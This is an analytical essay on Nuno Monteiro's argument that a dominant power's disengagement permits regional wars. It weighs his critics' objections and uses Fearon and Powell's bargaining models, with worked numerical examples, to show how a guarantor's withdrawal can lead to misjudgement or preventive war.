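# Disengagement by a dominant power and the regional wars it permits

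## What does it mean for a dominant power to disengage?

Disengagement is a strategy in which a dominant state stops upholding borders, alignments and the balance of power outside its own region. It withdraws its promises to defend other states, brings its troops home and leaves distant governments to settle their own disputes. Discussion centres on the United States, which came out of the Cold War with by far the strongest armed forces and kept them stationed around the world. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), the political scientist Nuno Monteiro put the American presence at more than 200,000 personnel, with over 1,000 facilities in more than 140 countries.

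In his 2011/12 article *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro argued that a dominant power can keep out of wars by leaving other regions, but that the states in those regions then become freer to compete, arm and fight one another. His argument belongs to realism, the school that explains world politics mainly by the distribution of power among states.

Realists use "anarchy" to mean that no authority stands above states to protect them or enforce their agreements. A government can never be sure what a neighbour intends, and if it fears that neighbour, it has to find its own protection. It may get a security guarantee, which is a stronger state's promise to defend it if it is attacked, such as the American promise to Japan. It may also balance, which means building up arms or alliances to offset another state's power. When several states that fear one another balance at the same time, they enter a security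 competition, a rivalry that may end in war.

### Great, major and minor powers

A unipole is the world's only great power, the one state able to fight sustained wars outside its own region. Monteiro distinguishes a unipolar world from an empire, where other states are no longer legally independent, and from a hegemonic system, where one state controls how all the others behave abroad. Under a unipole, other governments keep real freedom of action, especially on matters they care about more than the unipole does. Because they have this freedom, the unipole's departure from a region could change a great deal there.

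He divides all other states into major and minor powers. Major powers cannot match the unipole's reach, but they can deter any state from attacking them because they have a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. His examples are the nuclear-armed states other than the United States: Britain, China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia. Minor powers lack the means to deter the unipole. They include both Japan and the Pacific island of Niue, whose economy is about a millionth the size of Japan's.

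Monteiro knew that this looks odd, but he argued that differences within each group matter too little to his theory to justify a finer division. In a published roundtable on his book (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015), Jeffrey Taliaferro asked why North Korea, with its economy in shambles, should outrank Germany and Japan, which have large economies, sizable conventional forces and pivotal regional roles. Monteiro replied that he had considered more complex schemes and found that the simple one best captured the two differences he wanted to study: which states can project power across the world, and which can defend themselves. He said nuclear weapons were only the most straightforward present-day sign of the ability to defend oneself, and he had no objection to others adding an economic threshold for different questions.

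That defence is more convincing when the unipole stays than when it leaves. States are classed as major or minor powers by whether they can hold off the unipole. Once the unipole has gone, Japan's neighbours are concerned with how Japan compares with them, and the label "minor power" is almost useless for judging that.

### Three attitudes to the status quo

Unipolarity describes how power is distributed, but not what the unipole does with it. Monteiro distinguishes three strategies by the unipole's approach to the status quo. In his account, the status quo consists of territorial borders, political alignments (which states side with which) and the global distribution of power.

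Under defensive dominance, the unipole tries to keep all three parts of the status quo as they are. His example is the 1991 war, in which an American-led coalition restored Kuwait's border after Iraq had annexed the country. Under offensive dominance, the unipole tries to change at least one part in its own favour, as the United States did in 2003 when it invaded Iraq to install a friendlier government and end a suspected weapons programme. A disengaged unipole does not try to preserve the status quo and lets other states change it to suit themselves.

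A unipole can follow different strategies in different regions. On Monteiro's reading, the United States practised defensive dominance nearly everywhere between 1990 and 2001, but largely disengaged from Africa after it withdrew from Somalia in 1994. From late 2001 to 2005 it followed all three strategies at once, with offensive dominance in the Middle East, defensive dominance in Europe and East Asia, and continued disengagement from Africa.

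Sorting real policies this way is harder than the definitions suggest. The article classifies American policy in Europe during the 1990s as defensive dominance. But NATO, the American-led alliance in Europe, began expanding eastward in that decade, and taking in former Soviet allies plainly changes alignments. In the roundtable that Wohlforth and colleagues held, Monteiro treated NATO expansion as an attempt to revise the status quo and said that his theory would predict Russian opposition to it. Taliaferro described American strategy in Europe from 1991 to 2000 as offensive dominance. Disengagement is easier to identify, because it depends on whether the unipole is defending or changing anything in a region at all.

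Monteiro expects a new unipole to begin with some form of dominance, because it inherits alliances from the period before and, with no rival to restrain it, may be tempted to remake the world to its liking. Over time, the wars that follow may overstretch its forces and build opposition at home, though neither pressure makes withdrawal inevitable. *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (Monteiro 2013), a summary of his book written before its publication, argues that the unipole should keep its position when the benefits exceed the costs of war, and otherwise either disengage or try to improve its position. Monteiro described the consequences of withdrawal but recommended that the United States stay, because he thought its wars against minor powers cost it relatively little and it gained a good deal from being the leading power.

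### Where isolationism and offshore balancing belong

American foreign policy debates use other names for the options. Monteiro matched six of these names to his three strategies in a footnote to the 2011/12 article.

| Familiar label | What it prescribes | Strategy in the 2011/12 article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolationism | Force only to secure the unipole's survival and territory | Disengagement |
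| Offshore balancing | No advance commitments, but intervention abroad to prevent the rise of an equal | Defensive dominance |
| Selective engagement | Intervention in conflicts in strategically important areas | Defensive dominance |
| Collective security | Joint management of security through international institutions | Defensive dominance |
| Primacy | Regular use of force to further the unipole's interests, short of empire | Offensive dominance |
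| Global empire | Direct control over substantial parts of the world | Offensive dominance |

Isolationism is the only strategy on Monteiro's list that counts as disengagement. Surprisingly, he puts offshore balancing in the defensive group. An offshore balancer keeps its forces at home and promises nothing in advance, so its policy would ordinarily look much like withdrawal. But it stands ready to fight overseas if another state threatens to become its equal, and therefore still defends one part of the status quo, the distribution of power. For Monteiro, the strategies in the defensive group differ only in how they protect the unipole's position.

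Offshore balancing fits only loosely under defensive dominance, which by his definition also preserves borders and alignments, while an offshore balancer may let both change. It is also hard to separate from disengagement. He grants in the same article that even a disengaged unipole would probably feel threatened if one state came to dominate another major region, and a unipole that acted on that fear would be an offshore balancer.

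The labels matter because people apply conclusions about one strategy to another. Christopher Layne, a longstanding critic of American dominance, grouped offshore balancing and restraint as less engaged strategies and credited Monteiro with showing that a less engaged strategy would keep the unipole at peace. Under the 2011/12 mapping, that result holds only for isolationism.

### The prediction and the argument it answered

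If states are sorted into three ranks, there are six possible kinds of war, from great power against great power to minor power against minor power. With only one great power, the first kind cannot happen. Monteiro argues that the likelihood of each of the other five depends on the unipole's strategy.

If the unipole pursues dominance of either sort, its likely wars are with minor powers that resist it. In earlier periods, such a state could seek protection from a rival great power, but a unipolar world has none. Tariq Aziz, the Iraqi foreign minister, blamed this for his country's defeat in 1991, saying, "We don't have a patron anymore." Without a protector, a resisting state has to arm itself, preferably with nuclear weapons, and the unipole has reason to attack before the state succeeds. Other minor powers blunder into war by testing how much change the unipole will tolerate.

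If the unipole disengages, major and minor powers in the regions it has left fight among themselves. These conflicts can include wars between major powers, which a unipole practising defensive dominance would normally prevent. The unipole itself can expect peace, provided its withdrawal is complete and worldwide.

Monteiro limits the claim in several ways. He writes that the structure of the system gives states incentives, but that no one can tell from it which states will fight. Wars among other states can also happen under dominance, because a unipole busy in one place has less capacity to restrain states in another. His example is the Kargil War of 1999, in which India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought in Kashmir while the United States was bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo. The example is weakened by his footnote, which says that Pakistani planning for such an operation had begun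 years earlier and that the timing may have been a coincidence. Above all, the United States has never disengaged globally since the Cold War. Monteiro says outright that no record exists against which to test this half of the theory, so the prediction about withdrawal is a deduction.

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American predominance was both durable and peaceful. No state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so the contest for world leadership that had driven earlier great wars was over. The United States also had the means and motive to calm disputes among the major powers, and weaker states had good reason to side with it. Responding to Wohlforth, Monteiro accepted that war between great powers had become impossible, but rejected the idea that every minor power would decide that resistance would do it more harm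 than good. He also dropped the assumption, on which peace among the major powers depended, that the unipole would always practise defensive dominance.

According to the abstract of Wohlforth's article, the main threat to the existing order is that the United States will fail to stay involved. In a review of Monteiro's article, Wohlforth (2012) conceded that American predominance alone does not explain why major powers seldom fight, and that the explanation must also include the American choice to provide security in the most important regions.

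Wohlforth did not accept that unipolarity is violent. Monteiro had calculated that great powers spent 59 percent of their years at war in the unipolar period up to 2011, against 16 percent under the two superpowers of the Cold War and 18 percent in the earlier era of several great powers. The unipolar figure covers only the United States, which was at war for 13 of the 22 years, and Wohlforth called it a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". By broader measures, such as the number of wars, the number of dead or an individual's risk of dying in organised violence, he judged the period after 1990 the most peaceful since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century. Wohlforth's measures are better for judging overall violence, but they do little to weaken the prediction about disengagement, because the United States stayed engaged during the peaceful decades he describes.

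### Is the world still unipolar?

All of this assumes a unipole, and Layne denied that there was one. Under the test in Monteiro's book, a great power must be able to defend itself and to sustain military and political operations in at least one region beyond its own, on a level similar to the strongest state. In his contribution to the roundtable of Wohlforth and colleagues, Layne called the second requirement a "theory-saver" that conveniently excluded China. He pointed out that everyone counted Prussia and Habsburg Austria as great powers, though neither had overseas reach. He preferred the older test of self-defence, which China passes. He added that in 2014 the International Monetary Fund had announced that China's economy was the world's largest, adjusted for differences in prices.

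Monteiro replied that definitions can be more or less useful but not right or wrong, and that his picks out what is new about the period since the Cold War. When American leaders decided to invade Afghanistan and Iraq, they did not have to worry about a Chinese military response, as they had constantly worried about a Soviet one during the Cold War, because China could not fight a long campaign outside East Asia. Layne had claimed that the Soviet Union also lacked overseas reach until the mid-1960s. Monteiro countered that in May 1949 the American military judged Soviet forces able to advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. This answer is weaker than it seems, because the Soviet Union lay beside all three regions, and the assessment is therefore better evidence of what it could do along its very long frontier than of whether it could fight distant campaigns.

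The disagreement continued after the roundtable. *The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2023) acknowledged that the United States had become less dominant over twenty years but still placed it "safely above China" and far above every other country. Joshua Shifrinson agreed that the United States was the most powerful country, but replied that the essay's own indicators were evidence against unipolarity, which he called "an artifact of the past".

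East Asia is the hardest case for disengagement, and Monteiro gave two different answers about it. In the 2011/12 article, he wrote that a state that came to dominate an important region would count as the unipole's equal and end unipolarity. In the 2015 exchange, he maintained that the world would stay unipolar even if the United States pulled out of East Asia entirely, so long as China could not sustain operations beyond its own region. If the earlier answer is right, an American withdrawal that let China dominate East Asia would end the unipolar world to which the prediction applies. Under the later answer, the United States would still be a unipole, but it would stay out of the region while the states there dealt with China and with one another.

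## Why would wars follow in the regions it leaves?

While a unipole guarantees a weaker state's security, an attacker has to expect a war with the unipole as well, and will probably lose it. When the unipole leaves, there is no other great power to take over the guarantee, so a threatened state must rely on itself and its neighbours.

Monteiro treats each abandoned region as "a small-scale quasi system unto itself". If he is right, theories about relations among the world's great powers should also apply to the leading states of a single region. The outcome depends largely on whether the region has one leading state, two or several.

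Counting a region's powers is hard because Monteiro's article has no rule for where one region ends and the next begins. South Asia has two powers, India and Pakistan, unless China is counted as a third. China borders both, fought a war with India in 1962 and has long supplied Pakistan with arms.

### One leading state

Monteiro uses the term "nested unipolarity" for a region with one dominant state in a world with only one great power. He expects this to be rare and confined to peripheral areas, because the great power would be wary of any state that could dominate a more important region. Southern Africa after 1994 comes close to this. The United States had largely lost interest in the continent, and South Africa had by far the largest economy in the area and a stronger army than any of its immediate neighbours.

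He expects the same dangers there as under a dominant unipole, but on a smaller scale. Neighbours may provoke an attack by arming or by testing how much change the leading state tolerates. If the leading state wants change, it may make demands that a neighbour cannot accept without endangering its own survival. In September 1998 South Africa sent troops into Lesotho, the small kingdom it surrounds, to support the government during a mutiny. The intervention resembles defensive dominance, but it was brief, Lesotho's prime minister had requested it, and it fell far short of a war between states.

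The Western Hemisphere is the one region the United States cannot leave, so it shows what can happen around a single very strong state. Monteiro observed in 2011/12 that most countries there had chosen to accommodate the United States, and that the few that resisted, such as Cuba and Venezuela, had to be particularly careful about trying to acquire nuclear weapons. If the leading state is strong enough, its neighbours may give way and lose much of their freedom of action without a war.

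### Two leading states, or several

Monteiro expects most abandoned regions to have at least two leading states. He relies on a survey by the realist John Mearsheimer for the causes of conflict in these regions, adapting it from the world as a whole to single regions.

When a region has only two powers, the weaker one cannot find an ally there strong enough to make up the difference, so it is less likely to deter an attack. In December 1971, when India went to war over East Pakistan, no other South Asian state could have opened a second front on Pakistan's behalf. The war lasted about two weeks, and Pakistan lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh. Two powers also concentrate on each other, which raises tension over things that would otherwise matter little. India and Pakistan have kept soldiers on the uninhabited Siachen glacier since 1984, mainly to keep each other out.

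With three or more powers, there are more pairs of states that might come into conflict. Two powers make one pair, but six make fifteen. In a forecast Monteiro quotes, the political scientist Robert Lieber named six Middle Eastern rivals: Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Egypt, Syria and Israel. Several powers are also less likely to be evenly matched before they form alliances, so two or three can gang up on another, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did when they divided Poland between 1772 and 1795.

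Governments can also misjudge the balance of power more easily, because they have to estimate who will join a war as well as how strong their opponent is. In July 1914 German leaders misjudged whether Britain would fight alongside France and Russia. Finally, each threatened state may leave the others to resist an aggressor, which political scientists call buck-passing. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped someone else would bear more of the burden of stopping Germany, which meanwhile rearmed.

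These lists give every arrangement its own causes of war, so the theory cannot identify the regions in most danger. Two-power regions are supposed to be dangerous because no allies are available, and regions with several powers because allies are unreliable or may turn predatory. Monteiro acknowledges that scholars disagree on whether two powers or several make for more peace, and he concludes only that both kinds of region will see "significant levels of conflict".

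According to The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, Mearsheimer regards two roughly equal powers as the most stable arrangement, several evenly matched powers as the next most stable, and several powers with one far ahead of the rest as the least stable. If this ranking holds for regions too, an American departure would be especially risky in East Asia, where China is well ahead of Japan and South Korea.

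The prediction that major powers will fight each other has a further difficulty, because major powers today, unlike minor ones, usually have nuclear weapons. In the roundtable of Wohlforth and colleagues, Monteiro wrote that a nuclear arsenal virtually ensures a state's survival, which leaves it unclear why two such states would fight. Michael Beckley, another contributor, suggested an answer while criticising a different part of the theory. He argued that if nuclear deterrence is that reliable, it makes the world safe for conventional war. He cited research suggesting that Chinese leaders think along these lines. The Kargil War, Monteiro's only example of major powers fighting each other since the Cold War, was a limited conflict of this kind. The mechanism therefore gives more reason to expect small wars between major powers than all-out ones.

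### What a guarantor's departure changes

A simple calculation shows how a withdrawal could tempt an attacker. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose one state holds a territory worth 10 and its neighbour wants it. A war would cost each side 3. The neighbour would win with probability 0.6 if the two fought alone, but with probability 0.1 if a guarantor joined the defence. Call the chance that the guarantor joins *q*. An attack is then worth, on average,

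10 × [0.6 × (1 − *q*) + 0.1 × *q*] − 3 = 3 − 5*q*.

Attacking is better than leaving things alone only when *q* is below 0.6.

| Chance that the guarantor joins (*q*) | Attacker's chance of winning | Value of attacking | Attacker's share in deals that both sides prefer to war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 15% | −1.5 | 0 to 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 0 | 0 to 6 |
| 0.2 | 50% | +2 | 2 to 8 |
| 0 | 60% | +3 | 3 to 9 |

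If the guarantor pulls out its troops and *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the value of an attack rises from −1.5 to +2, even though neither state has become greedier or better armed. The neighbour may have wanted the territory all along, and only the guarantor's likely intervention made taking it a bad idea.

A smaller reduction might make no difference. If *q* falls only to 0.7, an attack still loses 0.5 on average. Local defence can also replace the guarantor. Even if the guarantor is certain to stay away, an attack gains nothing on average if the defender or its neighbours can cut the attacker's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.3. Some realists expect threatened states to strengthen their defences in this way, and advocates of restraint rely heavily on their argument.

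### Why a profitable attack is not yet a war

At *q* = 0.2 the neighbour would rather attack than get nothing, but the two governments can also make a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight when they could agree on the likely result in advance and avoid the losses of war.

In the example, each side has an even chance of winning when *q* is 0.2, so each expects to gain 5 from a war and lose 3 in fighting it, for a net gain of 2. Each should therefore accept any deal that gives it more than 2. Any division that gives the neighbour between 2 and 8 is better for both sides than war. The width of this range, 6, is the total the two sides would lose in fighting.

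Fearon shows that such a range always exists under three assumptions. The two governments must recognise that there is some true probability of victory, even if they do not know it. They must not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and they must be able to divide whatever they are quarrelling about. Although a holy site or a throne seems hard to divide, he argues that states can usually compensate one another with money or concessions on other issues. When they cannot, he thinks the obstacle generally lies in domestic politics.

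The guarantor's departure directly changes the terms of peace. At *q* = 0.9 the defender could keep the whole territory because its neighbour had no credible threat. At *q* = 0.2 it has to give up at least 2 or risk an attack. So far, the mechanism predicts demands and concessions in abandoned regions rather than wars, though the results may still be very bad for the weaker state.

The realist theorist Kenneth Waltz wrote, in a passage Fearon quotes, that under anarchy "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". Fearon replied that the lack of an enforcer explains why states are able to use force, but not why they would choose it over a less destructive agreement. Likewise, when a region loses its guarantor, something else must stop two governments from reaching an agreement. Fearon found two convincing explanations: governments have private information that they have reason to misrepresent,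 and they make promises that they cannot be trusted to keep.

### Misjudgement

Governments know more than their rivals do about their own armies, their willingness to fight and their friends' intentions. They could avoid a war by sharing what they know, but they also want a good deal and so have a reason to bluff. As a result, rivals discount even true warnings.

With the same numbers, this can lead to war after a partial withdrawal. Suppose the defender knows whether the guarantor will come, but its neighbour knows only that the chance is one in five. The defender will concede up to 4 if the guarantor is coming and up to 9 if it stands alone. The neighbour can therefore be sure of getting 4, but demanding 9 works four times out of five. Otherwise it starts a war against both the defender and the guarantor, which is worth −2 to the neighbour. Demanding 9 yields 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 on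 average, so the neighbour does so despite the one-in-five chance of war. The defender cannot prevent this by announcing that help is on the way, because it would make the same announcement if no help were coming.

If the chance of intervention were 0.9, the neighbour would lose 0.9 on average by making the larger demand, so it would settle for 4 and there would be no war. If the chance were zero and everyone knew it, the defender would give up 9, again without a war. On these assumptions, withdrawal is dangerous when it leaves the neighbour with a fairly confident but mistaken belief that the guarantor has gone for good.

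Two of Fearon's cases show how hard it is to correct such mistakes. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight, and their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid how firmly Berlin was backing Austria so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. Partly for this reason, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was harder for Austria or Germany to back down.

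In 1904 Russia and Japan disagreed about their relative military strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about nearby Russian forces and knew how far its own largely untested army had improved. It could not use this knowledge to get a better deal, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it.

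Disagreements like the one in 1904 could easily arise in abandoned regions. If a guarantor has kept the peace for decades, the local armies have little recent experience of one another, and no government can be certain which neighbours would come to its aid.

Misjudgement explains how wars begin better than it explains why they last. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that each side usually learns what the other can do within a few years of fighting, yet some wars continue long after that. He adds that better information can make war more likely. Britain made concessions to Hitler while unsure what he wanted, and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain that it could never satisfy him.

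### Rearmament and the commitment problem

In a commitment problem, states fight because one cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain once its power has changed. A guarantor's departure can create this problem by forcing the state it protected to rearm.

Until the defender finishes rearming, the neighbour has an advantage that it knows it will lose. It could accept a favourable deal now, but both sides know that the defender can demand better terms once it has rebuilt its forces. The neighbour may therefore start a preventive war, one fought because the attacker expects to be relatively weaker later. Fearon stresses that the neighbour fears "the peace it will have to accept" once the defender is stronger, and need not fear an invasion. He also notes that a third party able to guarantee agreements would solve the problem. A departing unipole may therefore do harm in two ways, by giving the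 defender a reason to rearm and by removing the one state that could have held it to its promises afterwards.

Rearmament does not always lead to this outcome. Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the value the two sides save by not fighting. In the example the surplus is 6. If the guarantor has gone completely and rearmament would cut the neighbour's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.1, the neighbour's expected share of the territory would fall from 6 to 1. This shift of 5 is slightly less than the surplus, so the defender can still offer the neighbour enough to keep the peace.

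The answer changes if the territory is worth 10 every year for ten years while each side still loses only 3 in total from a war. An immediate attack is now worth 0.6 × 100 − 3 = 57 to the neighbour. If it waits, the defender can hand over all of the first year's 10. After that, the defender is strong and could expect 0.9 × 90 − 3 = 78 from fighting over the remaining 90, so no one would believe a promise to give up more than 12 of that 90. The neighbour can therefore count on at most 22 from keeping the peace, which is less than 57, so it attacks.

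Much therefore depends on whether war does lasting damage to what the winner gains. Powell considers it more natural to assume that fighting destroys a fixed share of the benefits in every later year as well. If the two states care enough about the future, his condition for preventive war is then

*shift* × (1 − *d*) > *d*,

where *shift* is the change in the chance of winning and *d* is the share that the war destroys. For a shift of 0.5, war pays only if it would destroy less than a third of the value. After a guarantor leaves, preventive war is thus most likely where the abandoned state could rearm quickly and on a large scale, and where the attacker expects a cheap victory. A state that can rearm only slowly stays weak for longer, but gives its neighbour less reason to hurry.

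Concessions can create the same problem when the disputed territory has military value. Powell mentions the Golan Heights, which Israel captured in 1967, and Czechoslovakia in 1938. A state that gives up such ground is weaker in the next round of bargaining and may have to give up more. In one of Fearon's models, this leads to a long series of small concessions without a war, provided that each one changes the balance only slightly. Powell finds that a large enough jump in military advantage, such as control of a mountain pass might bring, can lead to war instead.

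He also describes how war can start without a shift in power. A state may prefer to fight if deterring an enemy indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate it. This could matter after a withdrawal, because a state that had shared its defence costs with a guarantor would have to pay them all itself.

Fearon and Powell treat the growth of a rival's power as something that happens on its own, for example through faster economic growth. But states choose whether to rearm, and that choice depends on what their neighbours can see. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment. When rivals can observe the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace holds. When they may not detect it, a state is tempted to arm in secret and present its new strength as an accomplished fact. Its rivals,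 knowing this, may strike without conclusive evidence. In an abandoned region, the greatest danger therefore comes from weapons programmes that are easy to hide. Peace under full visibility may still be unpleasant for a vulnerable state, because it remains vulnerable if it is deterred from arming.

These models leave some important wars unexplained. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) points out that they imply a rising state will keep the peace while its power grows. Yet Germany and Japan, which the paper describes as weak and rising, fought the Second World War. Knowing which local state is gaining strength is therefore not enough to predict who will attack.

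Commitment problems also arise outside the regions that a unipole has left. In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Beckley argued that they arise between particular pairs of states, however many great powers there are. He was criticising Monteiro's account of wars between the unipole and minor powers, but the point applies here too. A withdrawal matters to the extent that it changes the balance of power between two states, or how fast that balance is about to change.

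### Does disengagement permit wars or produce them?

Monteiro makes three claims of very different strength about whether disengagement leads to regional wars. In most of his 2011/12 article, he writes that disengagement "makes room for" conflict or "opens the door" to regional competition. Elsewhere in the article, he describes it as "always producing regional wars". In his 2015 reply in the roundtable with Wohlforth and colleagues, he writes that there is no reason to expect an abandoned region to be more peaceful than it would be in a world with two or more great powers.

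The mechanism supports the claim that disengagement permits wars. It also supports the slightly stronger claim that withdrawal raises the risk of war where a local state wants to change the status quo, the guarantor was the main thing stopping it, and local forces cannot take the guarantor's place. Even then, war follows only if misjudgement or a commitment problem prevents a deal.

The mechanism does not justify the word "always". A region may contain no state that wants its neighbour's territory badly enough to fight for it. The threatened states may defend themselves well, or they may give in. The word also fits badly with Monteiro's view that the distribution of power gives states incentives but does not determine what they do. A single abandoned region that stayed at peace for a long time would refute the claim that disengagement always produces wars, but not the claim that it permits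 them, which is therefore safer but harder to test. A war that follows a withdrawal does not prove either claim, since it might have happened anyway.

The 2015 comparison with a world of several great powers is easier to defend, but few policymakers are asking about it. A government considering withdrawal wants to know whether the region will be more violent than it is under the guarantee. Monteiro (2014), in his book chapter *The Sources of Conflict under Unipolarity*, observes that international conflict has been relatively low overall since the Cold War, despite the wars of the United States. If the American presence helped keep it low, a region could become much more violent after a withdrawal and still be no worse than it would be with several great powers in the world. The comparison also doesn't imply any minimum amount of war, since Western Europe was at peace for most of the Cold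 War, when there were two great powers. In the same reply, Monteiro goes further and says that the unipole's strategy affects the type of conflict but not its level. His argument cannot establish that, because it identifies ways wars might start but provides no way to estimate how many there would be.

Monteiro relies on other writers' forecasts because there has been no global American withdrawal to study. Stephen Rosen expected nuclear proliferation and arms races in Asia and the Middle East. Fareed Zakaria foresaw a world in which governments leave problems for one another to solve until the problems explode. Niall Ferguson warned of "an anarchic new Dark Age". Monteiro adds that American policymakers keep forces in Europe, Asia and the Middle East because they accept the same logic.

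The forecasts Monteiro quotes are weak evidence. They date from between 2003 and 2007, and several of the writers were arguing for American leadership. Rosen concluded that the alternatives to an American empire would be even less appealing. The writers also share much of Monteiro's premise that local rivals will compete once the United States stops restraining them, so their agreement does little to confirm it. None of the quoted passages gives a probability or a date. The beliefs of American officials help explain why the troops are there, but do not show what would happen if the troops left.

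Lieber's forecast is the most useful of the group because it names countries. He thought that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have strong reasons to acquire nuclear weapons, and that rivalry could intensify between India and Pakistan, in Southeast Asia and among the six Middle Eastern states already mentioned. He called major regional wars "readily conceivable" but did not claim that withdrawal always causes them.

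## Does the withdrawing power itself stay out of war?

Monteiro expects that a unipole will stay at peace if it withdraws completely, while the states it has left fight one another. The value of that peace depends on how many of the unipole's wars come from its presence abroad, and on whether any government could withdraw far enough to achieve it.

### The wars that withdrawal would avoid

Monteiro calculated his percentages of years at war by adding up the years each great power since 1816 spent in wars between states. A great-power year is one year for one great power, so the 44 years of the Cold War, which had two great powers, make 88.

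| Period | Great-power years | Years at war | Share at war | Wars involving a great power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several great powers, 1816–1945 | 791 | 143 | 18% | 33 |
| Two superpowers, 1946–1989 | 88 | 14 | 16% | 3 |
| One unipole, 1990–2011 | 22 | 13 | 59% | 4 |

The United States fought more often once it had no rival. The last row describes a single country, while the other two average several, so the averages could hide how often one superpower fought. But even if all 14 Cold War years at war had been American, the United States would have been at war for only 32 percent of that period. Monteiro also counts 46 years of American war between 1776 and 2011. Subtracting the 13 from 1990 onward leaves 33 war years in the 214 years before 1990, or about 15 percent.

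Wohlforth's reply that the world as a whole was unusually peaceful in those years doesn't change this, but another of his objections is stronger. Wohlforth (2012) noted that the long counterinsurgencies in Iraq and Afghanistan account for well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990. Both began as invasions but soon became fights against rebels on behalf of governments that other states recognised. A theory about the balance of power between states explains little about why those fights lasted so long. Monteiro himself later gave up comparing how warlike different periods are. In the roundtable of Wohlforth and colleagues, he called such comparisons futile because wars are too rare for the available data to settle the matter.

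*Don't Come Home, America*, by Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth, defends deep engagement, the strategy of keeping American alliances and forward forces in Europe, East Asia and the Middle East. By their count, Iraq alone accounted for 67 percent of American casualties in the wars since 1990 and 64 percent of the budget costs. Afghanistan accounted for 27 percent of the casualties and 26 percent of the costs. All the other interventions, including the 1991 war over Kuwait and the bombing campaigns in Bosnia, Kosovo and Libya, made up only a tenth of the costs and very few of the casualties.

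How much withdrawal would save differs greatly depending on whether one counts years at war or casualties. If the United States had never invaded Iraq, it would still have been at war for 13 of the 22 years, because the war in Afghanistan covers the same period. But it would have avoided two-thirds of its casualties without having to leave any alliance. Brooks and colleagues expected the memory of Iraq to restrain later governments, as the memory of Vietnam had kept the United States out of large ground wars for the rest of the Cold War.

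They conceded that a country with forces all over the world is more likely to use them than one that has brought them home for good. But they added that if the United States withdrew its troops but stayed ready to send them back, it would still be tempted to intervene.

A complete withdrawal would probably have kept the United States out of Kuwait, Kosovo and Iraq. Afghanistan is harder to judge, because that war followed an al-Qaeda attack on American soil. Osama bin Laden had named the American troops in Saudi Arabia among his grievances, so an earlier withdrawal might have removed one motive, but no one can say that it would have prevented the attack. Monteiro's theory covers terrorist groups only when they capture a state, so the peace he predicts for a disengaged unipole is peace with other governments.

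### Why the withdrawal has to be complete

Monteiro sets two conditions for this peace. The unipole must leave every region except its own, and it must leave completely, which means quitting its military alliances, withdrawing its security guarantees and bringing home its forces abroad.

His reasoning starts with the minor powers that resist the unipole and have no other protector. If the unipole leaves Europe and East Asia but attacks such a state in the Middle East, governments in the other two regions see that they could be attacked too, and they cannot be sure that the unipole has left for good. Those on bad terms with it keep arming, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and the unipole again has reason to strike before they succeed. Partial withdrawal from a region fails in the same way, because a unipole that keeps one alliance or a few air bases there still looks dangerous to its opponents.

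Meanwhile, the unipole restrains local rivals less, so they are freer to fight one another. A partial withdrawal should therefore bring both kinds of war. Monteiro writes that it would "compound the problems of disengagement with those of dominance".

The earlier example of the disputed territory shows how this could happen. The neighbour knows only the chance, *q*, that a guarantor will fight for the owner. It can safely demand 4, or gamble on 9 and face a war worth −2 to it if the guarantor comes. Demanding 9 is then worth

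9 × (1 − *q*) − 2 × *q* = 9 − 11*q*,

which is more than 4 whenever *q* is below about 0.45.

| Chance that the guarantor fights (*q*) | Average value of demanding 9 | What the neighbour demands | Chance of war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 9 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 9 | 20% |
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The guarantor takes part in all of these wars, because the owner refuses the larger demand only when help is coming. The guarantor's risk of war is zero while its commitment is strong. The risk jumps once the neighbour doubts that commitment enough to try the larger demand, and returns to zero only when the guarantor has certainly gone. On these assumptions, a guarantor that has mostly left is more likely to end up at war than one that has stayed or left entirely.

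The danger in the example comes from doubt about one promise, and a government can reduce that doubt without withdrawing everywhere. It might openly abandon one ally and commit unequivocally to defending another. It can also clarify a vague promise. After repeated tensions between China and Taiwan, American officials worried that their deliberately ambiguous policy could drag them into a war. According to Brooks and colleagues, the George W. Bush administration then made clear that it opposed both an unprovoked Chinese attack and provocative Taiwanese steps towards independence.

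In demanding that withdrawal be worldwide, Monteiro also assumes that governments in one region draw lessons from what the unipole does in another. They sometimes do. Two weeks after Baghdad fell in 2003, North Korean officials told American officials that their country had nuclear weapons. But North Korea had begun its nuclear programme during the Cold War and had American troops stationed just across its southern border, so it had reason to fear the United States even without the Iraq war.

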